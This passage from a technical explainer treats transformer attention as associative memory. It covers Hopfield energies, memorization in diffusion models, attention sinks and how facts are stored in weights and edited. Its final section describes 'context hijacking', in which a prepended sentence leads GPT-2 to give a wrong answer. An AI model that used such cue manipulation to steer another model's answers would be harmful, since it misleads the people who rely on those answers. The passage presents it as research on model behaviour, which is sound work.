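In the first case iteration erases the query, and in the second it converges to one example. Both fail because the update does not leave the best answer unchanged. When it does, repeating the update can help. Roy and Roy, in *Associative Retrieval as Test-Time Optimization in Transformer Attention*, report that repeated attention improved recall from partial or noisy cues by 13–16% on random vectors and compressed MNIST images. Their preliminary result fits the theory because the task was to retrieve a stored item. Whether to stop early therefore depends on whether the answer is among the keys.

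### Memorization and generalization in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start from pure noise and repeatedly apply a neural network that has learned to remove noise from training images, lowering the assumed noise level as they go. For a finite training set, the best possible denoiser is again attention with $\beta=1/\sigma^2$, now over the training images and with corrections for images of unequal length. As the noise falls, β rises and the attention weights concentrate on one image. Pham (2026) points out in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that a model that learned this denoiser perfectly could only reproduce its training data. Real networks can generate new images because they don't learn it perfectly.

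Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, studied how this happens as the training set grows. They trained diffusion models on four image collections, using 38 training-set sizes for each. They classified a generated image as memorized if it nearly matched a training image, spurious if it matched no training image but had near-duplicates among the generated images, and generalized if it had no near-duplicate in either set. Spurious images suggest that the model has resting states of its own.

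With little data, the models mostly reproduced training images. As the data increased, memorized images became rarer and generalized ones more common, while the share of spurious images peaked at intermediate amounts of data. One model repeatedly produced a spurious image of a shirt with one sleeve, although the shirts in its training set had two sleeves or none. In a simpler experiment with points on a circle, a model trained on two points reproduced them, and one trained on nine created additional low-energy points. With a thousand points, the low-energy region became a continuous ring, so the model could generate any point on the circle.

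The spurious states resemble the metastable blends of a Hopfield network, and Pham describes them as blending stored samples. But the sorting procedure detects repeated images rather than blends, and the 2025 paper explicitly doesn't claim that the spurious states are mixtures of training images. The ideal denoiser allows blends while noise remains, but every blend of distinct images splits as the noise approaches zero, so any that survive in finished images must come from the network's imperfect fit. Pham also cautions that spurious states mark the onset of generalization but haven't been proved to cause it. The measured share of spurious states also depends on the number of generated images, since a larger sample reveals more duplicates.

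*Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (Pham, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar transition in text. The models, with 24 million to 384 million parameters, start from random tokens and revise them all repeatedly, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers replaced some tokens in a sentence and checked whether the model restored them. Models trained on little text restored training sentences but altered unseen ones, even at positions that were still correct. With more training text, they became worse at restoring training sentences and better at restoring unseen ones, until the two rates were equal. The largest model needed the most data to reach this point.

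These models have no explicit energy function, but Pham, Zaki and colleagues argue that training a model to predict each token from the others is enough to create basins of attraction. They support this with a simplified model of binary units. They also measured the model's uncertainty about each token. It was close to zero for tokens that the model restored, but many tokens still had near-zero uncertainty in models that generalized. Low uncertainty about a word therefore doesn't prove that the model memorized the sentence containing it.

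### Generating new patterns with noisy attention

Attention can also produce new patterns without any training. Alswaidan and Varner (2026), in *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*, add random noise to repeated small updates:

$$q_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,q_t+\eta\,X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}q_t)+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\beta}}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\varepsilon_t$ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. At a high β, the state stays near a stored pattern. A lower β spreads the softmax weights more evenly and increases the noise, so the state moves between patterns.

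For random patterns of length 1, the transition occurs at a β of about $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Alswaidan and Varner derive this by finding where the scaled match scores begin to differ by about 1. Alemanno's condensation edge is nearly the same condition, and it also grows as $\sqrt d$ for patterns rescaled to length 1. With 64 dimensions, the formula gives 8, and simulations showed the transition between about 5 and 10.

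They tested the method on 100 images of the digit 3. At $\beta=200$, its outputs differed more from the stored images than did those of a variational autoencoder, a generator trained on the same images. But difference from the stored images is a weak measure of generalization, because random noise with the same mean and variance at each pixel differed even more. The noise had an average cosine similarity of 0.33 with the nearest stored image, compared with 0.45 for the method's outputs, which were also blurry.

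The protein results are stronger. Using only 68 stored sequences from one protein family, the method generated new sequences that matched the family's mix of amino acids and the correlations between positions better than the autoencoder's did, at equal novelty. A standard classifier assigned all the generated sequences to the family, though it did the same for all of the autoencoder's.

### Why pooling isn't composition

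Retrieval can therefore produce correct answers that are in none of the stored examples. This makes reasoning in language models harder to identify, because a new answer doesn't show that the model composed it from separate facts.

Suppose a prompt contains twelve badly scanned copies of a page that names the director of *Jaws*, each with different letters missing. An attention head that pools the copies could recover the full name even if no single copy contains it. One weighted average is enough to combine them because they are all evidence about the same name. Finding the director's year of birth requires a second lookup that uses the name, since the page doesn't give the year, no matter how many copies the head averages.

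The two processes also respond differently to interventions. If an answer pools twelve equally weighted copies, removing one should change it only slightly. In a two-step answer, replacing the director with another should change the year to match. If a model gives a new answer while attending broadly to similar passages, researchers should test for pooling before concluding that the model reasoned.

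## Where real transformers depart from the memory model

The equivalence holds for one query that searches a fixed set of keys once. In a transformer, all tokens search at the same time, their vectors change as a result, and the next layer searches again with different weights. Some of these departures rule out any energy function that falls throughout the computation. Others only require a different energy function, and researchers have built working transformers around a few of these functions.

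### Queries and keys come from different matrices

Let $x$ be the vector of the token that supplies the query and $y$ the vector of a token that supplies a key. Their match score, before scaling, is

$$x^{\top}L\,y\qquad\text{with}\qquad L=W_QW_K^{\top}$$

Swapping which token is the query and which is the key usually changes this score. For example, a pronoun used as the query can match strongly with the name it refers to, while the name used as the query matches only weakly with the pronoun.

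Any square matrix $L$ is the sum of a symmetric part, $S=\frac12(L+L^{\top})$, and an antisymmetric part, $T=\frac12(L-L^{\top})$. The antisymmetric part adds nothing to a quadratic energy, since $x^{\top}Tx=0$ for every $x$. *Balancing Fidelity and Diversity in Diffusion Models via Symmetric Attention Decomposition* (2026) splits the attention of image generators this way and attributes circulating movement to the antisymmetric part. Adjusting that part sometimes repaired images stuck in a flawed configuration, but too much adjustment disturbed good ones.

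How asymmetric the matrices become depends on training. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) compared the two parts in many trained models. It found that models that read a whole passage at once, such as BERT, had more symmetric matrices than models that write from left to right, such as GPT and Llama. During training, each pair of tokens changes $L$ by a multiple of the product of their vectors, with the predicted token on one side and the context token on the other. BERT learns to predict either token from the other, so the pair produces two changes that are roughly mirror images. A left-to-right model only predicts later tokens from earlier ones, so the pair produces only one of these changes.

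Most attention heads in left-to-right models are still more symmetric than random matrices. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, examined 9,512 heads in fourteen such models and found this for between 76% and 99% of the heads in each model. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a head can be only slightly more symmetric than a random matrix, in which the symmetric part makes up about half of the matrix.

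Even the symmetric part does not measure similarity. If $q$ and $k$ are a token's own query and key, its match score with itself is

$$q\cdot k=\tfrac14\|q+k\|^2-\tfrac14\|q-k\|^2$$

In GPT-2's smallest version, queries and keys have 64 numbers, so $S$ gets 64 positive eigenvalues from the first term and 64 negative ones from the second. O'Desky proves that this equal split holds for almost every choice of matrices if keys have at most half as many numbers as token vectors, and finds it in all 9,512 heads. In an autoassociative memory, a pattern's match score with itself is its squared length, which is always positive. But a token vector along one of a head's negative directions has a negative match score with itself, so the head shifts that token's attention away from similar tokens.

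A single lookup with fixed keys still has an energy, because the vectors $Ly_j$ can serve as its stored patterns whether or not $L$ is symmetric. Symmetry matters when every token is both a query and a key and all the tokens move at the same time. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) explains that symmetry makes it possible to treat this joint movement as descent on a shared energy, but learned matrices need not be symmetric.

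*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) relaxes the requirement to allow an asymmetric $L$ if its antisymmetric part has no effect on any pair of vectors in the space that the initial tokens span. The result also requires that $S$ keeps vectors within that space, that the value matrix equals $S$ and that the updates are infinitely small. This exception is narrow because the tokens stay in that space, where the asymmetry has no effect.

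The direction of attention also matters when interpreting a model, because an intermediate result has to exist before a later step can use it. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) proves that reversing every link in an attention matrix doesn't change a summary built from the symmetrized matrix, so such a summary can't show which token drew on which.

### Values aren't the stored patterns

The energy proof applies to lookups that return an average of keys, but an attention head returns an average of values. Because of this difference, there can be no energy function for repeated lookups in some cases.

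Suppose a memory has the keys $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the value of each is the other key. At $\beta=5$, the query $(1,0)$ returns almost exactly $(-1,0)$. Using that output as the next query returns almost exactly $(1,0)$, and the state alternates forever. No energy function, even a modified one, can fall at every step, because it would have to return to its starting value after two steps.

Farooq (2025), in *A Framework for Non-Linear Attention via Modern Hopfield Networks*, proposes an energy that does allow arbitrary values. It treats the attention weights $w_j$ as constants and assigns a possible output $z$ the energy

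$$E(z)=\frac12\|z\|^2-z\cdot\sum_j w_jv_j$$

This energy function is bowl-shaped with its minimum at the attention output, so no iteration is needed. But the same construction works for any vector, however it was computed, so the function is not evidence of retrieval. Farooq also studies nonlinear versions, most of which need an extra term to put the minimum in the right place.

### The memories change at every layer

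The theorems in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* hold the stored patterns constant. In a transformer, each layer changes the token representations, and the next layer uses its own matrices to compute new keys from them. A 96-layer model therefore takes one step in each of 96 energy landscapes, and a step that lowers the energy in one may raise it in another. Stopping after one step isn't necessarily worse, since Smart and colleagues found that continuing can ruin a good answer. But results about the states where repeated updates settle don't describe a stack of layers that each take only one step.

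*Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics* (2026) treats attention as one step of a continuous descent. It identifies regions around a resting state, called energy cells, that lie within the state's basin under both the continuous descent and suitable stepwise versions of it. This guarantee also assumes that the patterns stay the same.

Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, designed a transformer for which repetition does make sense. It replaces the stack of layers with one block that it applies again and again, and a single energy covers all tokens. For one head, the attention part of that energy is

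$$E=-\frac1\beta\sum_C\log\sum_{B\neq C}e^{\beta\,k_B\cdot q_C}$$

where $q_C$ is the query of token $C$ and $k_B$ the key of token $B$. Each token appears in this formula both as a query and as a key, so its gradient has two terms. The first is ordinary attention, with values that depend on the keys instead of having their own matrix. The second pulls a token toward the queries of the tokens that attend to it. It works like a reaction force in mechanics: if one token pulls on another, the other pulls back. With this term, the energy falls even if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ differ. Ordinary attention lacks it.

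The energy function also covers the rest of the block. A memory module replaces the MLP layer and uses the same matrix for its input and output. Hoover and colleagues define the energy on normalized token vectors and prove that the energy still decreases with their form of layer normalization.

They trained the model to complete photographs with half of the patches hidden. After 12 steps, it filled in fur and object boundaries well, but it sometimes missed overall structure, such as both eyes of a dog. Attention supplied nearly all the useful information about hidden patches in the early steps, and the memory module sharpened the patches later. A version for graphs had the best accuracy on seven of eight classification datasets. They left language for future work.

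Good performance may not require settling into a resting state, though. Tomihari and Karakida studied attention models that repeat the same layer, and measured whether small differences between two states grow or shrink as the layer repeats. In a memory that settles, they shrink. In the best-performing models, they neither grew nor shrank much, which put the models near the boundary between convergence and instability.

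### Causal masking and the rest of the layer

A left-to-right model can't include the Energy Transformer's reaction term, because the term would let later tokens change earlier ones. If the updates of two tokens are gradients of the same energy function, the effect of a small change in the first token on the second token's update must match the effect in the other direction. Causal masking removes the later token's effect on the earlier one but keeps the earlier token's effect on the later one, so the updates can't all be gradients of one energy function.

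Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, avoid the problem by giving each position its own energy. The tokens up to that position supply keys that stay fixed, and only the vector $x$ being updated changes. The energy is

$$E(x)=-\frac1\beta\sum_{\text{heads}}\log\sum_{j}e^{\beta\,(W_Q^{\top}x)\cdot k_j}$$

and one step of gradient descent gives

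$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\sum_{\text{heads}}W_Q\sum_j w_jk_j$$

An ordinary layer has the same form, except that it averages values instead of keys and uses a separate output matrix, $W_O$, to map the result back to the residual stream. The energy therefore requires each head to use one matrix for both keys and values, and another for both queries and outputs.

This energy leaves out the squared length of the state, so the update keeps the old state, as a residual connection does. The remaining energy is concave, so a gradient step of any size lowers it, by the tangent argument from the original derivation. But this energy has no minimum, so the state could keep growing if the steps went on forever.

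The other parts of a transformer layer cause smaller problems:

| Component | What it changes | Modification that keeps an energy |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connection | The layer adds the result to the state instead of replacing it | Leave out the squared-length term |
| Normalization | It rescales token vectors before the lookup | Define the energy on normalized vectors |
| Distance penalty (ALiBi) | It lowers the match scores of distant tokens | Put the penalty inside the exponential |
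| Rotary position encoding (RoPE) | It rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position | Rotate the returned vectors as well |
| Many heads | The layer adds up the results of several lookups | Add up the energies |
| MLP layer | It changes each token without searching the context | Use the same matrix on the way in and out |

Some of these modifications have side effects. When several heads share an energy function, the total energy can fall while one head's energy rises. With rotary encoding, a single lookup still fits the memory model, because one can treat the rotated keys as the stored patterns, with the same word at two different distances counting as two patterns. But a gradient step would also have to rotate the head's output, which ordinary rotary attention doesn't do. Xu and colleagues used distance penalties instead.

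They compared their layers with those of Llama-style language models with hundreds of millions of parameters. Their attention layers had only slightly worse perplexity, a measure of prediction error, with about half as many parameters as the standard ones. With two steps per layer instead of one, the attention layers could beat the standard ones, but three or more steps brought no consistent gain. MLP layers with shared matrices did worse than standard ones of the same size. Models built entirely from the new layers came close to the Llama models.

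At this scale, a language model can work well under constraints that give each layer an energy. Ordinary Llama models don't satisfy these constraints, so the experiment doesn't show that they minimize an energy too.

### Carrying match scores from layer to layer

Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, start from a more general Hopfield network. It has a hidden unit for each stored pattern, which holds that pattern's match score and takes time to adjust. Ordinary attention corresponds to the limit in which the hidden units adjust instantly. Masumura and Taki keep the delay, so the softmax in layer $n$ uses a running average of match scores:

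$$h_n=\alpha h_{n-1}+(1-\alpha)\,q_nK_n^{\top}$$

At $\alpha=0.5$, a layer's own scores count for half of the average, the previous layer's for a quarter, and so on. $\alpha$ also sets how much of the old state the layer keeps. The method adds no trainable parameters.

They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on Wikipedia text with and without the change. Perplexity fell from 22.87 to 20.70 for the small model and from 20.85 to 19.61 for the medium one. In Llama-style models it fell less, from 14.49 to 14.29 on the same text. The change also kept token vectors from becoming too similar. In the ordinary medium GPT-2, the most common cosine similarity between two tokens was 1. This peak disappeared with the running average.

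This extension does not restore the falling energy. Masumura and Taki use separate matrices for matching and output, which they note violates the assumption behind the energy proof. Their results show that Hopfield theory is a good source of ideas for new designs, but they provide less evidence about how ordinary transformers work, since those have no such running average.

### Attention sinks

The softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to one, so the head has to put weight somewhere even if the context contains nothing it could use. It can put that weight on an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes evidence that sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, in some models close to zero, so a head that attends to one effectively does nothing.

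*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) makes this precise. Let $s_0$ be the sink's scaled match score and $w_0$ its weight, and assume that its value is zero. The head's output is then the average it would return without the sink, multiplied by

$$1-w_0=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_0-\ell}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \ell=\log\sum_{j\ge1}e^{s_j}$$

where $j$ runs over all the other tokens. The quantity $\ell$ is the log-sum-exp from the Hopfield energy. The sink therefore sets a threshold: if the other tokens match the query poorly, $\ell$ is small and the output is close to zero. The original memory model has no such option and always returns a pattern or a blend.

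Sinks can greatly distort $k$, the measure used to classify BERT's heads. Suppose a head puts 95% of its weight on the sink and spreads the rest evenly over 100 other tokens. Then $k$ is 1, as if the head had retrieved a single pattern, but without the sink $k$ would be 90. The head's output is a plain average of the other 100 tokens' values, shrunk to a twentieth of its size.

Causal masking makes the first token especially suitable for this role. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes, attention never updates that token with information from the rest of the text. If every text starts with the same marker token, its key and value in each layer are the same for every text. They are part of the context memory, but their content comes entirely from the weights.

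Sinks are a consequence of the softmax, at least for some tasks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which the model must respond to a trigger token and do nothing elsewhere. It proves that any accurate one-layer softmax model puts nearly all its attention on the sink wherever there is no trigger. Attention with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to one, can solve the same task without a sink. The survey reports similar results in practice. For example, adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which is equivalent to adding a key with a score of zero and a value vector of zeros, reduced the weight on the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

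*BOS Summary* (2026), however, cites an argument that the sink carries global information that shapes the output. Researchers should therefore check that a sink token's value vector is negligible in the head they are studying before leaving the token out.

### Stored patterns can be results of computation

As the Dallas example showed, a sharp head may be retrieving an intermediate result, which can have different origins. Suppose the vector at "Dallas" contains Texas by layer 20. An MLP layer may have supplied Texas from the weights, or an attention head may have copied it from an earlier statement in the prompt that Dallas is in Texas. If the prompt described the state only through clues, the model may have worked it out from them.

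All three histories could leave the same vector at that position. A head computes its output only from the query, keys and values. If these are the same in all three cases, so are the match scores, the margin, the attention weights, their entropy, the energy and the output, and no measurement of that lookup can tell the cases apart. A modified energy wouldn't help, because it would be a function of the same vectors.

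This argument assumes that the vectors are exactly equal, but in a real model they may not be. Texas might be represented more weakly, or in a later layer, when the model infers it than when it recalls it, and some statistic might detect the difference. But memory theory doesn't predict such a difference, so a researcher would have to find it by experiment and check that it holds for other questions and models.

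The problem is smallest in the first layer, where keys and values depend only on each token and its position, so the search can't find results derived from other tokens. Even there, the head's value and output matrices could turn "Dallas" into Texas, which would combine a search of the context with recall from the weights. In later layers, keys and values can contain anything that earlier layers computed.

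This applies to keys as well as values. A query for a state can find the position of "Dallas" only if earlier layers have marked that position as containing a state. A large margin over the other keys may therefore reflect how well earlier layers prepared the key. Memory theory takes the separation between stored patterns as given, but in a transformer it is partly a result of the computation the researcher wants to explain.

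### What still holds for a single head

Even if all these objections hold, the memory model can still describe one head on one prompt. Once the earlier layers have run, the head's keys are fixed, and the head compares its query with them once. The attention weights are then exactly those of a modern Hopfield network, and the earlier margin-based bound applies.

The same numbers also show how stable the lookup is. If the best key $k_1$ beats another key $k_j$ by a margin $m_j$, it stays ahead as long as the query changes by less than

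$$\frac{m_j}{\|k_1-k_j\|}$$

For example, if the margin is 4 and the keys are 8 apart, any change to the query shorter than 0.5 leaves $k_1$ ahead of $k_j$. A researcher can therefore calculate, before altering the query, the smallest change that could redirect the head.

Much of this follows from the softmax formula, and treating attention as kernel smoothing gives the same weights. Memory theory adds bounds and capacity estimates that relate the margin to the number of competing keys. Its results about resting states and basins of attraction don't apply, because the attention head runs only once.

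This local description is still useful for finding intermediate steps. Suppose the head that contributes most to the answer "Austin" puts 95% of its non-sink attention weight on the position of "Dallas". That shows where the head got its input, and so which position to investigate. Finding out how information about Texas got there still requires intervening on earlier layers.

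## How facts are stored in a model's weights

If a prompt mentions Dallas but not Texas, the link between the two has to come from the weights. A softmax lookup only determines how much each position in the current prompt contributes, so it can't supply the link. Because the weights have a fixed size, all the facts have to share them, instead of each having its own vector as patterns do in a modern Hopfield network.

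### A matrix as a sum of facts

The simplest weight memory is the linear key–value memory described earlier, with subjects as keys and answers as values. Let $e_x$ be the vector that represents subject $x$ (its embedding), $f(x)$ the correct answer, and $u_y$ the vector the model uses to score answer $y$. The memory is one matrix:

$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^{\top}$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is entry $i$ of the answer times entry $j$ of the subject. Multiplying $W$ by a subject's embedding gives

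$$We_x=(e_x\cdot e_x)\,u_{f(x)}+\sum_{x'\neq x}(e_{x'}\cdot e_x)\,u_{f(x')}$$

The first part is the right answer's vector, scaled by the squared length of the subject's embedding. The rest is crosstalk from the other facts, each weighted by how much its subject's embedding overlaps with this one. The model then scores every answer by the dot product $u_y\cdot We_x$ and picks the one with the highest score.

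Suppose the subjects are the Eiffel Tower $(1,0)$, the Colosseum $(0.6,0.8)$ and Big Ben $(-0.6,0.8)$, and the answers are Paris $(1,0)$, Rome $(0,1)$ and London $(-1,0)$. The three outer products add up to

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.6&-0.8\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

| Subject | Output | Score for Paris | Score for Rome | Score for London |
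|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1.6, 0.6) | 1.6 | 0.6 | −1.6 |
| Colosseum | (0.32, 1) | 0.32 | 1 | −0.32 |
| Big Ben | (−1.6, 0.28) | −1.6 | 0.28 | 1.6 |

All three answers are correct, although there are more facts than dimensions and no output equals an answer vector. The top left weight, 1.6, is the sum of 1 from the Paris fact and 0.6 from the London fact, so it doesn't belong to either fact alone.

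This memory fails when we add a fourth fact. Let the Statue of Liberty be $(0.8,0.6)$, which has a cosine of 0.96 with the Colosseum, and let New York be $(0,-1)$. Once we add the outer product for this fact, the memory returns "Paris" for both the Colosseum and the Statue of Liberty. No other choice of the four weights would store all four facts either.

### Why the limit is near d² instead of d

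*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a $d\times d$ matrix built this way can store about $d^2$ associations, up to logarithmic factors, if the embeddings are random and every subject has a different answer. A 1982 Hopfield network with $d$ units also has about $d^2$ connections, but it holds only about $0.138d$ patterns.

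The difference arises because a Hopfield network has to restore all $d$ units of a pattern, while recalling a fact only requires identifying one token from a vocabulary of $M$. A random pattern contains $d$ bits of information, but identifying a token takes only $\log_2 M$ bits, or about 16 for 50,000 tokens. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $d^2$ weights can store around $d$ full patterns or $d^2/\log M$ facts. In the example, the output for the Eiffel Tower is 0.85 away from the vector for Paris, which would be a poor reconstruction, but it still scores higher with Paris than with any other city.

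This result requires overlapping embeddings. If all subjects had orthogonal embeddings, there would be no crosstalk, but only $d$ subjects would fit. The result also depends on the assumption that no two subjects share an answer, which real facts violate (many landmarks are in Paris, for example). Nichani and colleagues note that without this assumption, the capacity of a linear memory may fall to about $d$.

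Two groups found the exact limit in 2026. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, give a short argument for it. With $n$ random facts, the right answer has a score of about 1, and each wrong answer has a random score with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt n/d$. The highest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above zero. It reaches the right answer's score when

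$$d^2=2n\ln n$$

They prove that this is the true threshold for large $d$. Some matrix stores all the facts if $d^2$ is above it, and no matrix does if $d^2$ is below it. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* used methods from statistical physics to reach the same number by studying an easier problem, in which each subject has a separate set of wrong answers.

Barnfield and colleagues prove that the plain sum of outer products works if $d^2$ is more than $8n\ln n$, four times the threshold for the best matrix. In the plain sum, the scores of right answers fluctuate as much as those of wrong ones, so the margin between them must allow for both the highest wrong score and the lowest right one. This doubles the required margin and so quadruples the required $d^2$. According to *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, the best matrix avoids this by raising each right answer's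 score only just above that of its highest-scoring rival.

For $d=1{,}000$, the formulas give these numbers:

| Memory | Formula | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 Hopfield network | $n=0.138d$ | 138 |
| Plain sum of outer products | $d^2=8n\ln n$ | 13,000 |
| Best possible matrix | $d^2=2n\ln n$ | 47,000 |
| Matrix that ranks nearly every right answer in the top tenth | $n=0.25d^2$ | 250,000 |

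These are again limits for large $d$. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the third number to about 67,000. The last row comes from a criterion they introduce for cases where later layers can still refine a list of candidates.

An attention head can also act as a weight memory, because its value and output matrices together map what it reads to what it writes. The product of these two matrices has a low rank, which limits how many independent directions it can use. The physics calculation suggests that a linear memory with a quarter of the full rank, and therefore half as many weights, still holds roughly 60% as many facts as a full-rank one.

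### MLP layers as key–value memories

An MLP layer with $m$ hidden neurons can be written in a form that resembles attention:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that sets negative numbers to zero, or a smoother version of it. Each neuron compares the input with its key $w_i$ and adds its value $v_i$ in proportion to the match. These keys and values are learned in training and are the same for every prompt, unlike those of an attention head. The match strengths also don't have to add up to one, as attention weights do. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed this reading of the MLP layers in trained language models in 2021.

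It is tempting to conclude that each neuron holds one fact, but a layer can hold many more facts than it has neurons. Nichani and colleagues prove that an MLP can store about $md$ associations, again up to logarithms. Their construction gives the neurons random keys and chooses the values so that, if the layer is wide enough, the output is approximately

$$\sum_{x'}(e_{x'}\cdot e_x)^k\,u_{f(x')}$$

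This is the linear memory with each overlap raised to the power $k$. Raising the overlaps to a power reduces crosstalk, as it did when Krotov and Hopfield used higher powers in the 1982 network. The MLP doesn't have to store the subjects as separate vectors, because the random neurons approximate the powers.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, show that the memory form is even more general. Write the layer as $\mathrm{MLP}(z)=B\phi(z)$, where $\phi(z)$ contains the activations of the hidden neurons. Take any $F$ inputs $x_i$ with their outputs $y_i$, and let $\hat\Sigma$ be the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}$. If $\hat\Sigma$ is invertible, then for every input $z$

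$$\mathrm{MLP}(z)=\frac1F\sum_{i=1}^{F}y_i\,\phi(x_i)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z)$$

Since $y_i=B\phi(x_i)$, the sum equals $B\hat\Sigma\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z)=B\phi(z)$. This identity also holds for an untrained MLP with random weights, and for any set of inputs that makes $\hat\Sigma$ invertible, so it isn't evidence that a layer stores facts.

Their experiments are more informative about how a transformer uses such a memory. The experiments placed an MLP that stored a set of facts after a trained attention layer, which had to find the subject among meaningless tokens. The MLP answered every clean query correctly once each right answer outscored the wrong ones. The whole model became reliable only when the right answers led by a larger margin, because attention never isolates the subject perfectly, so the MLP receives a noisy query.

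Real embeddings also cluster, as the Colosseum and the Statue of Liberty did in the example. Garcia and colleagues derive penalties for crowded keys and crowded values, and formulas that include these penalties closely matched the measured margins. So the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how many facts fit.

### Combining a subject with a relation

Recalling a fact requires both a subject, such as "France", and a relation, such as "capital". Nichani and colleagues built an artificial task around such pairs. Each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among noise tokens, and the model has to produce the answer for that pair. They prove that a single transformer layer can solve this task in two ways.

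One solution uses only attention. The heads find the subject and the relation, and for each one, their value and output matrices return the sum of all the answers associated with it. The sum for "France" includes its capital, its president and so on, and the sum for "capital" includes every capital. Paris is the only answer in both sums, so it has the highest score. In the other solution, the heads only copy the subject and the relation to the last position, and the MLP maps the sum of the two vectors to the answer.

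Experiments with trained models confirmed this. The number of facts the models could learn grew in proportion to their total number of parameters, whatever their shape. For a fixed set of 1,024 facts, larger attention matrices could make up for a smaller MLP, and vice versa. Attention always needed a minimum size because finding the subject and the relation also takes parameters.

The attention-only solution adds two associations, but neither lookup depends on the other's result. It has no intermediate answer that a researcher could replace, the way Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California. Several heads contributing to the same answer is therefore not a sign of two-step reasoning.

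Nichani and colleagues also followed the training of a simplified attention model on 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers per relation. The model first spread its probability over all 32 answers. Its prediction error then fell to $\ln 8$ and stayed there for a while, which is the error of a model that guesses evenly among the 8 answers that fit the relation. At this stage the model ignored the subject, which is like answering a question about the capital of France with a random capital. It learned to use the subject only later. They call this a hallucination stage and prove that it occurs if there are many more subjects than relations, so that each relation appears in far more training examples than each subject. A large model might do the same with subjects it has rarely seen, but these experiments don't test that.

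A capacity theorem only shows that suitable weights exist. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied when gradient descent finds them. Their model had to find one marked token in a sequence of random tokens and learn its label from a finite number of examples. For short sequences, close to the minimum number of both parameters and examples was enough. Long sequences required more examples or larger embeddings, because overlapping embeddings make it harder to learn which token to attend to. The theory covers only three steps of gradient descent, but the pattern was similar with longer training.

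### Do facts sit in identifiable neurons?

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores particular facts by disrupting its representation of a fact's subject and then restoring its internal activations piece by piece. Restoring the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token did the most to recover the right answer. They could also change a fact by adding a single outer product to one MLP matrix, as the linear memory model would suggest. A year later, Geva and colleagues reported that early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its position, attention carries information about the relation to the last position, and attention heads in later layers then extract the requested attribute.

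This evidence supports a role for MLP layers, but not the stronger claim that each fact is stored in a specific place. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that Meng's method is a poor guide to which layers are best to edit when changing a fact. Jingcheng Niu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the methods used to find and edit "knowledge neurons" also work on grammatical patterns, such as whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", so they don't isolate knowledge.

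Capacity is another reason to doubt that each neuron stores one fact. Suppose a layer has $d=1{,}000$ and $m=4{,}000$. With one fact per neuron, it would hold 4,000 facts. If it spread facts over all its neurons, it could hold on the order of $md$, or 4 million, divided by a logarithmic factor. If models get wider while keeping their proportions, one fact per neuron also means that the number of facts grows only as the square root of the number of parameters. Nichani and colleagues cite measurements in which the number of facts grew in direct proportion to the number of parameters. Garcia and colleagues also reject storage in individual neurons as an explanation because it would waste capacity. A model could still give a few frequent facts their own neurons, since the argument is only about the total number of facts.

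If facts share weights, changing one risks damaging others. Garcia and colleagues avoided this in small transformers by replacing the whole MLP with a new one built for the revised set of facts. This changed the intended facts almost perfectly and left the rest intact, while the score of earlier editing methods fell to as low as 30% when they edited a tenth of the facts. But the replaced MLP stored only a known list of facts. Nobody has such a list for a real language model, where the same layers also do other work.

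Nichani and colleagues leave open whether large models use this kind of memory at all, and whether a given fact is stored in the attention matrices or the MLP. In their task, either can substitute for the other as storage, which suggests that the second question may not have a single answer.

### Context hijacking

A memory that responds to cues should be easy to mislead with the wrong cues. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) showed this in language models in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* GPT-2 completed "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but completed it with "Chicago" when they put the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" in front. They call this context hijacking, because the added sentence is true and shouldn't change the answer.

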